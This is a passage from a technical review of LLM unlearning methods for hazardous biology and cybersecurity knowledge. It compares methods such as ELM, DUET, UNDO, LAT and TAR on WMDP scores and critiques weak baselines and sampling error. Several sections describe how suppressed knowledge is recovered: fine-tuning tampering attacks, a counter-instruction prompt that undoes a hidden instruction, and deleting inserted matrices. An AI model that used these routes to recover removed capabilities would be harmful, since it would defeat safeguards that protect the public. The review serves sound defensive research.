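Every biosecurity score ends several points above chance, too large a gap to be explained by sampling error. On Zephyr, Gandikota and colleagues measured 30.5% and 27.3% for RMU, so the two methods' forget scores are practically the same. They claim that ELM's advantage is fluency. They had the models write about hazardous subjects and measured the text's perplexity, which is how improbable the text is under a separate language model (lower is better). Zephyr's perplexity was 6.0 before unlearning, 10.9 after ELM and 24.8 after RMU.

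The result did not hold for the two Llama models, where text from the RMU versions had the lower perplexity. That comparison is hard to interpret because RMU had removed much less knowledge from those models. Text can also have low perplexity without making sense, and Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that ELM's text is sometimes incoherent in meaning.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time on Zephyr. Without the retain loss, biosecurity accuracy fell to 24.3%, the lowest in the experiment, but the model also lost its general ability, with MMLU falling to 23.6% and MT-Bench to 1.2. Replacing the novice-expert target with a random one left biosecurity accuracy at 57.9% but lowered cybersecurity accuracy to 28.7%, close to the full method's 27.2%. The contrast between novice and expert therefore seems to matter mainly for biosecurity.

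Linear probes on the ELM model's activations did little better than chance at every layer. The model's activations on forget texts were abnormal in size in the early layers but returned to normal by the middle of the network, whereas under RMU they stayed abnormal throughout. A search for jailbreak prompts had not succeeded after 5,000 steps. These tests don't measure relearning, but later comparisons by other teams do.

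### A prompted teacher: DUET

Telling a model to act as if it knew nothing about a subject works fairly well and requires no training, but anyone who can remove or override the instruction can recover the knowledge. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) uses distillation to try to build the effect of such an instruction into the weights. The teacher is the original model with the instruction, and the student is the same model without it.

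For each question x, the student learns to match the teacher's logits for the K tokens that the teacher ranks highest:

L = average over questions of Σ ℓ(z_student(k | x), z_teacher(k | instruction, x))

Here z is a logit, the sum runs over the K tokens, and ℓ is a Huber loss, which limits the influence of very large differences. Zhong and colleagues set K to 1,000. They match only the logits for the start of the answer, expecting the rest to follow from it. They use the same loss for questions the model should still answer, because the instruction should hardly change the teacher's replies to them. Using one loss for both means they don't need to choose a retain weight λ.

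DUET also needs little data. A language model turned the WMDP forget texts into 200 questions for each subject, and another 100 questions served as the retain set. The method doesn't need the hazardous answers because the teacher supplies the logits.

Zephyr's biosecurity accuracy fell from 63.7% to 29.4% and its cybersecurity accuracy from 43.7% to 26.6%. In the same comparison, the accuracies after RMU were 31.9% and 26.9%. The differences between the two methods are too small to rank them, because the scores come from 500 questions, according to the paper, which gives a standard error of about two points.

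The baselines do not fit that description, however. RMU's exact scores, 31.89% and 26.93%, are not possible on 500 questions, but they match 406 right answers out of 1,273 and 535 out of 1,987, the full sizes of the two tests. DUET's scores match 147 and 133 right answers out of 500. Zhong and colleagues may therefore have tested DUET on a sample of the questions and RMU on all of them.

MMLU rose from 58.1% to 60.6% after both DUET runs. Removing knowledge is unlikely to have caused this gain, which may come from training on questions and answers in general, since plain refusal training with the same retain questions also raised MMLU to between 60 and 61%. Refusal training left biosecurity accuracy at 64.8%, as expected, because it makes refusals more likely without changing how the model ranks the answer letters. DUET copies a thousand logits per question, so it transfers much more of the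 teacher's behaviour than the refusal itself.

Zhong and colleagues tested how well the models resisted a prompt to ignore earlier instructions when answering questions about the Harry Potter books. They measured how far the replies overlapped with the correct answers. The prompted teacher's score rose from 4.5 to 37.6, close to the 40.0 of the model without any instruction, while DUET's rose only from 6.0 to 7.3. DUET is clearly harder to undo by prompting than its teacher, but this experiment does not test what further training could recover.

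### A damaged student: UNDO

Lee and colleagues' experiments suggest that a simple way to make unlearning last is to suppress the knowledge with any standard method, then distil the suppressed model into a new one with random weights. The new model learns to copy the suppressed model's behaviour but has none of its weights, where the hidden knowledge could survive. However, this takes nearly as much compute as training a model from scratch.

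UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs) is a cheaper compromise. The student starts as a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

N is a set of random weights, β sets the amount of noise, and α sets how far the student moves from the suppressed model. The student is an exact copy of the suppressed model when α is 0, and a fresh random model when α and β are both 1. Lee and colleagues then train the student to match the suppressed model's predictions on general text until the student recovers its ordinary abilities.

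In the experiments with Korean and arithmetic, a higher α slowed relearning but increased the compute needed for distillation. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as a model trained only on filtered data and needed 60 to 80% of the compute. Perfect filtering would require labels for all the training data, while UNDO needed labels for about 0.01% of it.

For WMDP, Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, Google's open model with about two billion parameters. They first suppressed biosecurity or cybersecurity knowledge with RMU or with entropy maximisation, which trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens on forget texts. The original forget and retain texts worked badly, especially in biology and for methods other than RMU. Lee and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to tell the two sets apart by their many superficial differences, without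 forgetting anything the benchmark tests. They had another language model rewrite the texts as questions and answers, which makes their set-up easier to compare with DUET than with most work on RMU.

They then set α to 0.25 and β to 0, which added no noise and shrank every weight by a quarter. This destroys no information, since dividing the weights by 0.75 would restore the suppressed model exactly. Any lasting removal must therefore happen during distillation, when the student rebuilds its abilities from a worse starting point.

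UNDO slowed relearning in both domains and with both suppression methods, against the strongest of seven kinds of further training. It also lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.88 points. Gemma starts at only about 55%, so this is roughly a sixth of its margin over guessing. When Lee and colleagues compared methods at similar MMLU scores, UNDO was among the best on biosecurity and competitive on cybersecurity, but it did not have the clear lead it had on Korean and arithmetic.

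The researchers blame insufficient distillation. They trained the student on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the two trillion Google used to train Gemma. With α at 0.6, recovery had taken about 35% of the training data in the language experiment and 20% in the arithmetic one. In a separate series of Gemma runs, the short distillation did poorly at repairing heavier damage.

| α | MMLU after distillation |
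|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The table supports part of the explanation, because at the α that worked well in the small experiments, Gemma never recovered from chance level. It is still a prediction that more data would give UNDO the same lead on WMDP. Lee and colleagues argue that a developer with the original training data and more compute would not face this problem, and many developers distil their models anyway to make them cheaper to run.

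In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Distillation robustifies unlearning*, one commenter called the UNDO results "underwhelming" and interpreted the general method as a form of data filtering. A model that produces noise on harmful text is in effect a classifier, so distilling it resembles using that classifier to filter the training data. On this view, the main saving is that one model serves as both classifier and teacher, and a classifier that needs less compute might work as well. The objection concerns compute more than durability. If it is right, though, the suppressed model's ability to recognise hazardous text limits how much hazardous knowledge distillation can keep out of the student.

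### Disturbed activations: LAT

Latent adversarial training works on the original weights and makes unlearning harder by adding an opponent. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024), each training step on a forget text has two parts. The opponent first looks for a small change δ to the model's activations that makes the forget text as likely as possible:

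δ* = the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that minimises loss(h(x) + δ, forget text)

An ordinary unlearning step then updates the model with δ* still applied, which trains it to suppress the knowledge even when the perturbation pushes its activations towards recalling it. The limit ε keeps the perturbation too small to overwrite the activations.

In RMU+LAT, the opponent changes the activations just before the layer where RMU computes its loss, and RMU must still steer the resulting activations towards its random vector. Sheshadri and colleagues also combined LAT with a form of gradient ascent that uses −log(1 − p) as its forget loss, where p is the probability of the next token. This form is milder than the gradient ascent in the previous section. Its gradient is p/(1 − p) times as large, a factor that is 1 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01, so the gradient shrinks as the model forgets.

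Adding LAT lowered gradient ascent's biosecurity score on Zephyr from 37.4% to 26.9% and RMU's cybersecurity score from 28.4% to 24.4%, measured right after unlearning. With RMU, it also lowered the MMLU score by 1.2 points. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained every model very briefly on two forget texts and recorded each model's highest score. The table shows the mean of three runs, with standard errors. It also shows accuracy on AGIEval, a set of questions from human exams, before this further training.

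| Method | AGIEval | Biosecurity after relearning | Cybersecurity after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 30.2 | 63.0 ± 1.5 | 42.2 ± 0.9 |
| Gradient ascent + LAT | 32.1 | 55.4 ± 3.8 | 40.0 ± 1.1 |
| RMU | 35.8 | 50.3 ± 5.8 | 35.0 ± 1.2 |
| RMU + LAT | 33.7 | 43.0 ± 7.4 | 31.0 ± 2.0 |

The original model scored 39.5% on AGIEval, 62.5% on biosecurity and 43.2% on cybersecurity. Two texts were enough to undo all of gradient ascent's effect on biosecurity. Across the experiments, relearning closed 75% of the gap to the original model when LAT was not used and 60% when it was.

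LAT does better in all four comparisons in the table, but none of the differences reaches two standard errors. RMU+LAT ends 7.3 points below RMU on biosecurity, but the standard error of that difference is about 9.4 points. The consistent direction makes chance a less likely explanation, but the average benefit is modest. A model that loses most of its protection after training on two texts is much less robust than the oracle in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

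### Simulated fine-tuning: TAR

LAT disturbs activations and hopes that the result also resists changes to the weights. TAR (tampering attack resistance) trains against changes to the weights directly. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a model that has already unlearned a subject by a simpler method. An inner loop copies this model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. An outer loop then adjusts the model's actual weights so that the attacked copy does worse:

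L(θ) = λ_TR · average over attacks of L_TR(θ + Δ) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Δ is the change that the simulated attack makes to the weights. An exact gradient would have to account for how a different starting point alters all 64 steps, which would take a great deal of computation. TAR instead treats Δ as fixed, so it computes the gradient at the attacked weights, θ + Δ, and applies it to θ. The retain loss combines ordinary training on harmless text with a penalty for changing the model's activations on that text. Training runs for 750 outer steps.

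The choice of L_TR mattered. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to maximise the attacker's own loss on forget texts. This training made the loss spike during the first few steps of the attack, but the attacker then recovered quickly. Maximising the entropy of the attacked model's predictions worked better, and eventually held the attacker back throughout the 64 steps.

The finished models, based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, were tested with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. The MMLU scores exclude subjects related to the knowledge each model was supposed to lose.

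| | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, original model | 70.5 | 46.4 | 47.8 |
| WMDP, TAR before attacks | 28.1 | 23.6 | 28.4 |
| WMDP, TAR after attacks (average) | 35.2 | 28.6 | 27.1 |
| WMDP, RMU after attacks (average) | 64.9 | 42.2 | 46.0 |
| MMLU, original model | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| MMLU, TAR | 54.7 | 60.7 | 56.5 |
| MMLU, RMU | 65.8 | 66.8 | 67.6 |

Fine-tuning attacks restore most of the knowledge that RMU suppressed but, on average, little of what TAR suppressed. Before the attacks, the two methods score similarly on biosecurity, at 28.1% for TAR and 31.2% for RMU, and RMU lowers MMLU scores far less. RMU would therefore look like the better choice if judged only by the ordinary forget score and MMLU.

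TAR makes unlearning more durable but lowers MMLU scores by 10.6 points on average. The biosecurity model loses 12.6 points, or 30% of the original model's margin over guessing. The score excludes subjects related to the unlearned topic, so it doesn't measure any damage to ordinary biology knowledge. A separate version of TAR, which protects refusals instead of unlearning, lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.1 to 6.3, so TAR can also reduce conversational ability.

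The averages after the attacks hide some failures, which matter because an attacker can try many kinds of fine-tuning and needs only one to work. TAR's biosecurity score rose by an average of 7.1 points over 26 attacks, and about four complete recoveries would produce that average if the other attacks had no effect. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR was less resistant to some kinds of fine-tuning, particularly those unlike the attacks in the inner loop. They argue that developers can add such attacks to the simulation as they discover them. This would protect the model against known attacks but leave its resistance to new ones uncertain.

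They also exclude attackers who use jailbreak prompts or can pay for a large part of training a model from scratch. Getting TAR to work may take considerable tuning. Lee and colleagues tried it as a baseline for UNDO but, in the time they spent, found no settings that left the model with reasonable general ability.

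## What the authors of each method report

Most published WMDP scores come from papers that introduce a new method and compare it with older ones. The inventors choose and tune the older methods and decide which results to publish. They know their own method better than the older ones, so it probably performs close to its best in their tables, while the older ones may not. A low forget score in such a paper is good evidence that the method can reach that score, but weaker evidence that it outperforms the others.

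### The WMDP paper's own comparison

Li and colleagues compared their method with LLMU, SCRUB and SSD on Zephyr-7B. LLMU combines gradient ascent on forget texts with training on random answers. SCRUB alternates between moving the model's predictions away from the original model's on forget texts and moving them closer on retain texts. SSD shrinks the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

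In each pair in the table, the first number comes from the original release of the benchmark, which introduced the CUT method, and the second comes from the shorter revised version, which introduced RMU.

| Model and method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5 / 63.7 | 42.9 / 44.0 | 58.5 / 58.1 | 7.33 / 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 59.5 / 59.5 | 38.2 / 39.5 | 45.2 / 44.7 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
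| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 43.4 / 43.8 | 37.3 / 39.3 | 51.9 / 51.2 | 1.43 / 1.43 |
| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 55.2 / 50.2 | 34.0 / 35.0 | 41.5 / 40.7 | 5.48 / 5.48 |
| Zephyr-7B, CUT / RMU | 29.3 / 31.2 | 24.9 / 28.2 | 57.0 / 57.1 | 7.20 / 7.10 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3 / 75.3 | 45.8 / 49.7 | 72.9 / 72.6 | 7.65 / 7.65 |
| Yi-34B, CUT / RMU | 30.9 / 30.7 | 29.2 / 29.0 | 69.0 / 70.6 | 7.11 / 7.59 |

Sampling error cannot explain the gaps between methods. On Zephyr, RMU's biosecurity score is 12.6 points below SCRUB's, and a gap of about 3.7 points would be statistically significant. None of the baselines keeps both MMLU and MT-Bench close to their original levels. Li and colleagues did not test the baselines on Yi because they had done poorly on Zephyr. Replacing CUT with RMU did not lower the forget scores on Zephyr. The clearest benefit was on Yi, where the loss on MT-Bench shrank from 0.54 points to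 0.06.

SSD's biosecurity score differs by five points between the versions. This is hard to explain by the removal of 247 questions alone, because the SSD model would have had to get about 81% of them right, while the original Zephyr got about 75% right. According to the project's README, mirrored by Ecosyste.ms, the maintainers also edited questions to fix formatting and character-encoding problems. Those edits may explain part of the difference. The baselines' MT-Bench scores are identical in both versions, so Li and colleagues either rescored the same models on the edited questions or trained new ones and kept the old MT-Bench scores.

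Li and colleagues tuned the baselines, searching 36 combinations of settings for LLMU, 36 for SSD and at least 18 for SCRUB, but the methods were poorly suited to the task. SCRUB and SSD come from image classification, and they suggest that SCRUB did badly because it needs most of the data that taught the model the unwanted knowledge. For LLMU, they cut each forget text to 200 characters, or about 30 words, which leaves little of a scientific paper. Activation steering beat these three adapted older methods by a wide margin, but none of the three was a strong method designed for this kind of task.

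### What CUT removed besides hazardous knowledge

Li and colleagues also reported how CUT affected related MMLU subjects.

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B, before → after | Yi-34B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| College biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 88.2 → 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 47.0 | 67.0 → 52.0 |
| Computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
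| All subjects | 58.5 → 57.0 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

Both models end close to chance on virology, so CUT removed introductory virology about as thoroughly as the hazardous biology it targeted. The computer-security part has only 100 questions, so Zephyr's 13-point loss is uncertain, but Yi's 38-point loss is far too large to be luck. If all subjects count equally, Zephyr's loss in virology lowers its overall MMLU score by only half a point.

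In side experiments, Li and colleagues used RMU to make Zephyr forget ordinary school and university subjects, and it again damaged some related knowledge. When RMU removed law, accuracy on two law subjects fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, but accuracy on jurisprudence, which the model was supposed to keep, also fell, from 71.3% to 37.0%. When RMU removed economics, accuracy on the target subjects fell from 60.2% to 27.3%, while accuracy on econometrics, the neighbouring subject, fell only from 45.6% to 41.2%. The damage to nearby knowledge therefore depends on the subject, and it is large for law and virology.

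CUT's inventors also reported that further training restored the cybersecurity score of Mistral-7B, the base model for Zephyr, after they had applied CUT to it. According to the paper's text, this training used the retain texts, but according to the figure caption, it used the forget texts. If it used the retain texts, an attacker could reverse the unlearning with ordinary programming material, which is easy to find.

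### How the newer methods try to improve on RMU

RMU has since become the standard method to beat. Asif and Amiri (2025), in *OFMU*, object to adding the forget and retain losses with a fixed weight. They argue that a model should forget first and recover its general ability afterwards. Each round of their method begins with a few steps, usually five, that increase

Φ(θ) = L_f(θ) − β · cos(∇L_f, ∇L_r)

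Here L_f and L_r are the ordinary training losses on the forget and retain texts, and ∇ marks their gradients. If the two gradients point the same way, raising the forget loss also raises the retain loss, so the cosine term favours weights where this overlap is small. The method then takes one step to reduce

L_r(θ) + ρ · ‖∇Φ(θ)‖²

The second term penalises moving the model away from a point where Φ is flat, which is meant to stop the repair step from undoing the forgetting. The weight ρ grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each round.

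Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, alter activations, as RMU does, but choose the layers by experiment. They corrupt the model's input, restore the activations of one component at a time and measure how far the probability of the right answer recovers. On Zephyr this led them to layers 6 to 9. Their forget loss compares each new activation with the original:

L_forget = −(2/β) · average of log σ(β · (1 − cos(h, h_orig)))

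RR also lowers this cosine but stops when the two activations are at right angles. KUDA's loss continues to fall beyond that point, and β controls how quickly the push weakens. When the activations are at right angles, the push has 95% of its initial strength if β is 0.1 and 24% if β is 2.

KUDA also restricts how training can change the model's weights. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. If an update ΔW satisfies x·ΔW = 0 for every retain input x, then x·(W + ΔW) = x·W, so the layer's output for retain texts doesn't change. The updates that meet this condition form a null space. Retain inputs have at least a small component in almost every direction, so Fang and colleagues allow updates in the directions where that component is small.

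Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, use a similar restriction in a method called UUE. It leaves the original weights alone and inserts a matrix U after selected layers. U starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and UUE then computes an update E by minimising

‖(U + E)·H_F + A_F‖² + λ·‖E‖²

H_F contains the model's activations on forget texts. A_F contains altered activations that make the model more likely to reproduce those texts, and the plus sign steers the new activations towards the opposite of A_F. Because the problem is quadratic, a single formula gives the best E once A_F is known. Zou and colleagues stop RR at right angles because they reason that an opposite vector still contains the same information, and that reasoning applies directly to UUE.

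A null-space restriction protects only what the retain texts use, and it also limits forgetting. Wang and colleagues show that no permitted update can change the forget activations if they lie entirely in directions the retain texts use strongly. This is most likely to happen with knowledge that hazardous and ordinary biology share.

Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, change which words the model has to forget. Gradient ascent normally penalises "the" as much as the name of a gene. Their entropy-guided token weighting (ETW) gives each token the weight

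ω_i = n · H_i / (H_1 + … + H_n)

where n is the number of tokens and H_i is the entropy of the model's prediction at position i, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of one half. If one other token has the remaining half, the entropy is 0.69. If a thousand tokens share it equally, the entropy is 4.15, so the right token gets six times the weight, although the model was equally confident in it.

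On TOFU, ETW distinguished words that carry the answer from filler words better than competing weighting schemes. Virology papers and source code may be harder, because a model is also uncertain about reference numbers and arbitrary variable names, which carry little hazardous knowledge. ETW's weights always average 1, so ETW changes how gradient ascent is distributed within a text but, unlike NPO, doesn't weaken it as the model forgets.

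### Margins over RMU and sampling error

The next table compares RMU with OFMU, KUDA and UUE, using results reported by the inventors of the three new methods. Each cell gives RMU's accuracy, the new method's accuracy and, in brackets, the new method's lead, calculated before rounding. A positive lead means lower accuracy on WMDP or higher accuracy on MMLU. Asif and Amiri report WMDP results as 100% minus accuracy, so their figures are converted back to accuracy here.

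| Method and model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFMU, Zephyr-7B | 28.7 / 27.2 (+1.5) | 31.7 / 29.6 (+2.1) | 74.2 / 74.6 (+0.4) |
| KUDA, Zephyr-7B | 29.2 / 29.9 (−0.7) | 27.9 / 26.8 (+1.1) | 56.9 / 57.1 (+0.2) |
| KUDA, Llama-3.1-8B | 30.0 / 29.2 (+0.8) | 26.3 / 25.0 (+1.3) | 58.3 / 60.6 (+2.3) |
| KUDA, Qwen3-8B | 36.5 / 28.4 (+8.1) | 34.4 / 26.2 (+8.2) | 60.0 / 68.9 (+8.9) |
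| UUE, Phi-1.5B | 45.7 / 40.5 (+5.3) | 31.7 / 28.3 (+3.3) | 41.0 / 41.6 (+0.6) |
| UUE, Zephyr-7B | 40.9 / 37.0 (+3.9) | 30.4 / 33.8 (−3.3) | 42.4 / 48.7 (+6.3) |
| UUE, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 46.9 / 31.6 (+15.3) | 28.3 / 22.9 (+5.4) | 57.2 / 59.0 (+1.8) |
| UUE, Yi-34B | 51.2 / 45.2 (+6.0) | 29.0 / 27.4 (+1.6) | 70.6 / 71.0 (+0.4) |

At these scores, a lead must be roughly 3.5 to 3.8 points on biosecurity and 2.9 on cybersecurity to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison. OFMU's leads are smaller than this on both, with 95% intervals of about −2.0 to +5.0 points on biosecurity and −0.8 to +5.0 on cybersecurity.

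Asif and Amiri nevertheless call the gains statistically significant. They trained each method five times, and the standard deviation between runs was only 0.3 to 0.6 points, so another run would probably give the same ranking of OFMU and RMU on the same questions. But a benchmark comparison also has to allow for error from the choice of questions. Five models guessing independently would differ by more than a point, so the small spread suggests that the runs mostly got the same questions right. If so, averaging them does little to reduce that error. A paired test could still find the difference significant, but only if the two methods' results on individual questions had a correlation above about 0.8 for biosecurity and 0.46 for cybersecurity.

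KUDA and RMU are practically tied on Zephyr. With KUDA, the model answers about nine more biosecurity questions correctly than with RMU, and 22 fewer cybersecurity questions. Fang and colleagues combine the two subjects into a removal score, which is 0.888 for KUDA and 0.867 for RMU, and they describe KUDA as removing 88.8% of the hazardous knowledge. The published scores fit the harmonic mean, across the two subjects, of the share of Zephyr's original margin over 25% that each method removed. That margin is only 19 points on cybersecurity, so a point there counts about twice as much as a point on biosecurity, which is why KUDA scores higher.

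The formula closely reproduces the printed scores, except for NPO on Zephyr. NPO's printed score of 0.68 is higher than SimNPO's 0.57, even though NPO left accuracy higher on both subjects. The formula gives NPO 0.46, so the printed figure is probably an error.

On Llama-3.1-8B, KUDA's leads on WMDP are again within sampling error, but its 2.3-point lead on MMLU is not, because MMLU has about 14,000 questions. On Qwen3-8B, all three leads are much too large for sampling error to explain, but it is unclear whether RMU was run with its best settings.

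### Weak and copied baselines

Fang and colleagues attribute RMU's poor result on Qwen3 to the model's different architecture, including its greater number of layers, but poor tuning would produce the same result. For CUT, Li and colleagues set the weight on the retain loss to 5,000 for Zephyr and 7 for Yi, a roughly 700-fold difference. RMU's settings may vary as much, so reusing one model's settings on another can easily remove too little hazardous knowledge and do too much damage to general ability.

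Wang and colleagues tuned UUE by grid search but used published settings for the baselines wherever they existed. In their tests, RMU on Zephyr scores 40.9% on biosecurity, while Li and colleagues got 31.2% with the same method and model. UUE scores 37.0%, which is better (lower) than Wang and colleagues' RMU result but clearly worse than Li and colleagues'. On cybersecurity, UUE does worse than Wang and colleagues' RMU, and the two methods' averages across both WMDP scores differ by only a quarter of a point. UUE's low-rank variant, which has fewer adjustable parameters, does slightly better than UUE, at 35.8% on biosecurity and 33.1% on cybersecurity, but still worse than Li and colleagues' RMU.

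The gap in general ability is harder to judge. RMU scores 42.4% on MMLU in Wang and colleagues' table and 57.1% in the WMDP paper. Wang and colleagues say their measure focuses on subjects close to biosecurity and cybersecurity. In the WMDP paper, four such subjects average 46.1% after CUT, so the choice of subjects could explain much of the gap.

The comparison on Yi-34B has a more serious problem, because Wang and colleagues list RMU's biosecurity score as 51.2%, while the WMDP paper lists it as 30.7%. Their figures for the original model match the WMDP paper exactly, as do RMU's 29.0% on cybersecurity and 70.6% on MMLU, so they probably copied those numbers. UUE leads RMU on biosecurity by 6.0 points if the higher score is used, but trails by 14.5 if the lower one is.

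UUE's largest lead, 15.3 points on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, also depends on a doubtful baseline. The table lists the original model at 47.2% on biosecurity and 70.8% on cybersecurity, but the inventors of ELM and TAR measured about 71% and 46%. Wang and colleagues seem to have swapped the two scores in that row. If they also swapped RMU's scores but not UUE's, RMU's biosecurity score would be 28.3%, lower than UUE's.

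Some of OFMU's figures are also puzzling. Asif and Amiri say they used Zephyr, but their model scores 74.2% after RMU on what they call an MMLU subset, while the unmodified Zephyr scores 58.1% on the full test. Their table also includes a "retrained" model that never saw the forget data. Fang and colleagues consider such a model unavailable for WMDP because hazardous knowledge is spread throughout the training data. The retrained model scores 21.4% on biosecurity, which is significantly below chance, and ignorance of the subject alone would not explain that.

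Their TOFU results cast further doubt on how well they tuned the baselines. In one table, RMU nearly destroyed Llama-2-7B when removing 5% of the fictitious authors, leaving it with a general-ability score of 0.02. In another table, which used the same model and random draws of 5% of the authors, RMU left the model almost unharmed, with a score of 0.58.

Tuning one method more than another can give it a lead even when the two are equally good. If 36 settings all reduce a model to independent guessing on biosecurity, the lowest of the 36 scores will on average be about 2.5 points below 25%. A team that chooses its own method's settings by WMDP score and runs RMU only once can therefore gain a lead larger than OFMU's by chance alone.

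Testing the chosen model on new questions would remove this advantage. Li and colleagues ran a similar test with 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive. CUT lowered accuracy on these about as much as on the public questions. With so few questions, the margin of error is about eight points either way, so the test can confirm a large drop but can't rank methods with similar scores.

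In a separate experiment, Fang and colleagues tuned RMU and KUDA to forget about equally well, which makes their MMLU scores easier to compare. They used harmless texts on subjects close to the forget set as retain texts. Average WMDP accuracy was 29.2% for RMU and 28.7% for KUDA, and MMLU accuracy was 51.9% for RMU and 54.5% for KUDA. RMU's MMLU accuracy was five points lower than in their Wikitext experiment, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that RMU works better when the retain texts do not resemble the forget texts.

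They also tested which part of KUDA gave it its advantage. Adding the null-space restriction to KUDA's loss raised MMLU from 52.5% to 55.5%, while adding it to RMU's loss lowered MMLU slightly. The advantage seems to come from combining the new loss with the restriction. This is better evidence for KUDA than its near-tie with RMU on Zephyr, though it still comes from the method's inventors.

### Filters and prompts

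A developer can also keep hazardous knowledge from users without training the model. A filter can block questions and answers on forbidden subjects, or a hidden instruction can tell the model to act as if it knew nothing about them. Both take little compute and largely preserve ordinary abilities if harmless questions rarely trigger them. They are obvious baselines for any unlearning method, but the WMDP comparisons by Li, Asif, Fang, Wang and their colleagues include neither.

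Output filters are hard to compare with RMU partly because the usual scoring procedure uses the logits of the answer letters. A filter doesn't change those logits, so Zephyr with a perfect filter would still score 63.7% on biosecurity. If the test required a written answer, the same filter would block every reply and the score would be zero. Neither score is comparable with RMU's 31.2%. The usual test can measure the effect of an instruction to feign ignorance, because the instruction does change the logits.

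The standard objection is that these measures leave the weights unchanged. Wang and colleagues warn that hostile prompts may still extract the knowledge, and Asif and Amiri call prompt-based methods brittle. The DUET experiments support this, since a single counter-instruction undid most of the hidden instruction's effect. With an open-weight model, an attacker doesn't need a hostile prompt and can run the model without the filter or instruction.

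The objection is weaker for models that run only on a company's servers, because users can't switch off a filter there. Li and colleagues designed their method for this setting. They propose that companies give ordinary users the unlearned model and approved researchers the original. A filter would allow the same arrangement with a single model, since the company could turn it off for approved users. To show that unlearning is worth the loss of performance in virology and computer security, its inventors would need to compare it with a good filter under the same attacks.

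UUE has a weakness similar to a filter's, although its inventors classify it as a method that updates parameters. All its changes are in the inserted matrices, so removing them restores the original model. Wang and colleagues present this as a practical advantage, which it is for a company that keeps the model on its own servers. But anyone who downloaded the model could also delete the matrices, unless the developer had first merged them into the ordinary weights.

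## Eight methods trained by one team on one model

One remedy for uneven tuning is for a single team to train every method on the same model and texts. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with eight methods in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They mainly tested whether attacks could restore the removed knowledge, and the attacks succeeded to some extent against every method. They first had to train and measure the unlearned models, and those measurements are one of the few direct comparisons of methods on WMDP.

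### Models, texts and checkpoints

The team started every model from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and removed only biosecurity knowledge. The forget set was 1,600 passages from WMDP's biology papers, and the retain set was up to 1,600 passages from Wikitext, each at most 512 tokens. The eight methods were GradDiff, RMU, RMU+LAT, RR, ELM, TAR, and two others that alter activations, RepNoise and PB&J. The comparison leaves out NPO, SimNPO, UNDO and the methods that train refusals.

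With most methods, longer training removes more knowledge but also damages the model more, so the result depends on when training stops. Che and colleagues therefore saved eight evenly spaced checkpoints (copies of the model) from each method's training and publicly released all 64. For each method, they report the checkpoint with the highest "unlearning score", which combines forgetting with general ability.

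The team started from each inventor's implementation and kept its way of changing the weights. GradDiff, ELM and RR train LoRA adapters, and the other five change the model's own weights. The team then adjusted the settings of all eight methods until each made gradual progress over the eight checkpoints and reached a high unlearning score by the end.

### RepNoise and PB&J

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, designed RepNoise for a different problem. They wanted to stop people from downloading a chat model and fine-tuning it to comply with harmful requests. The loss has three parts:

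L = L_retain + α · L_noise − β · L_harmful

L_retain and L_harmful are the ordinary training losses on harmless and harmful text, so the last term is gradient ascent. L_noise measures how far the distribution of the model's activations on harmful text is from Gaussian noise. Gradient ascent can make a harmful text improbable while the model's inner layers still carry the information needed to produce it, and fine-tuning can then quickly restore the output. Rosati and colleagues added L_noise to address this, since activations that were pure noise would carry no information about the text. RepNoise applies its noise loss at every layer, whereas RMU applies its forget loss at only one.

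In their main experiment, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers and had a classifier rate the model's harmfulness from 0 to 1. Across six versions of this attack, the model with RepNoise never scored above 0.13. A model trained with the same loss but without the noise term scored between 0.26 and 0.77, so the noise term provided most of the protection. Rosati and colleagues did not design RepNoise for WMDP, though, and preventing harmful answers to everyday requests is a different task from removing facts found in virology papers.

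PB&J, short for "PullBack & proJect", deletes parts of the activations. In the simplest case, a projection removes whatever lies along one direction d, a vector of length one:

h → h − (h·d)·d

PB&J searches for projections that most worsen the model's predictions on the forget set while changing its outputs on a broad retain set as little as possible. Che and colleagues ran eight rounds with one projection each, on layers 3 to 6. PB&J changes only the directions it deletes, which may be why it did so little damage in their tests.

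### How the unlearning score works

The score subtracts the loss in general ability from the drop in biosecurity accuracy, then divides by the largest drop that would make sense, from the original accuracy to chance level:

score = [(B_orig − B_new) − (U_orig − U_new)] / (B_orig − 0.25)

B is biosecurity accuracy. U is a weighted average of three tests of general ability:

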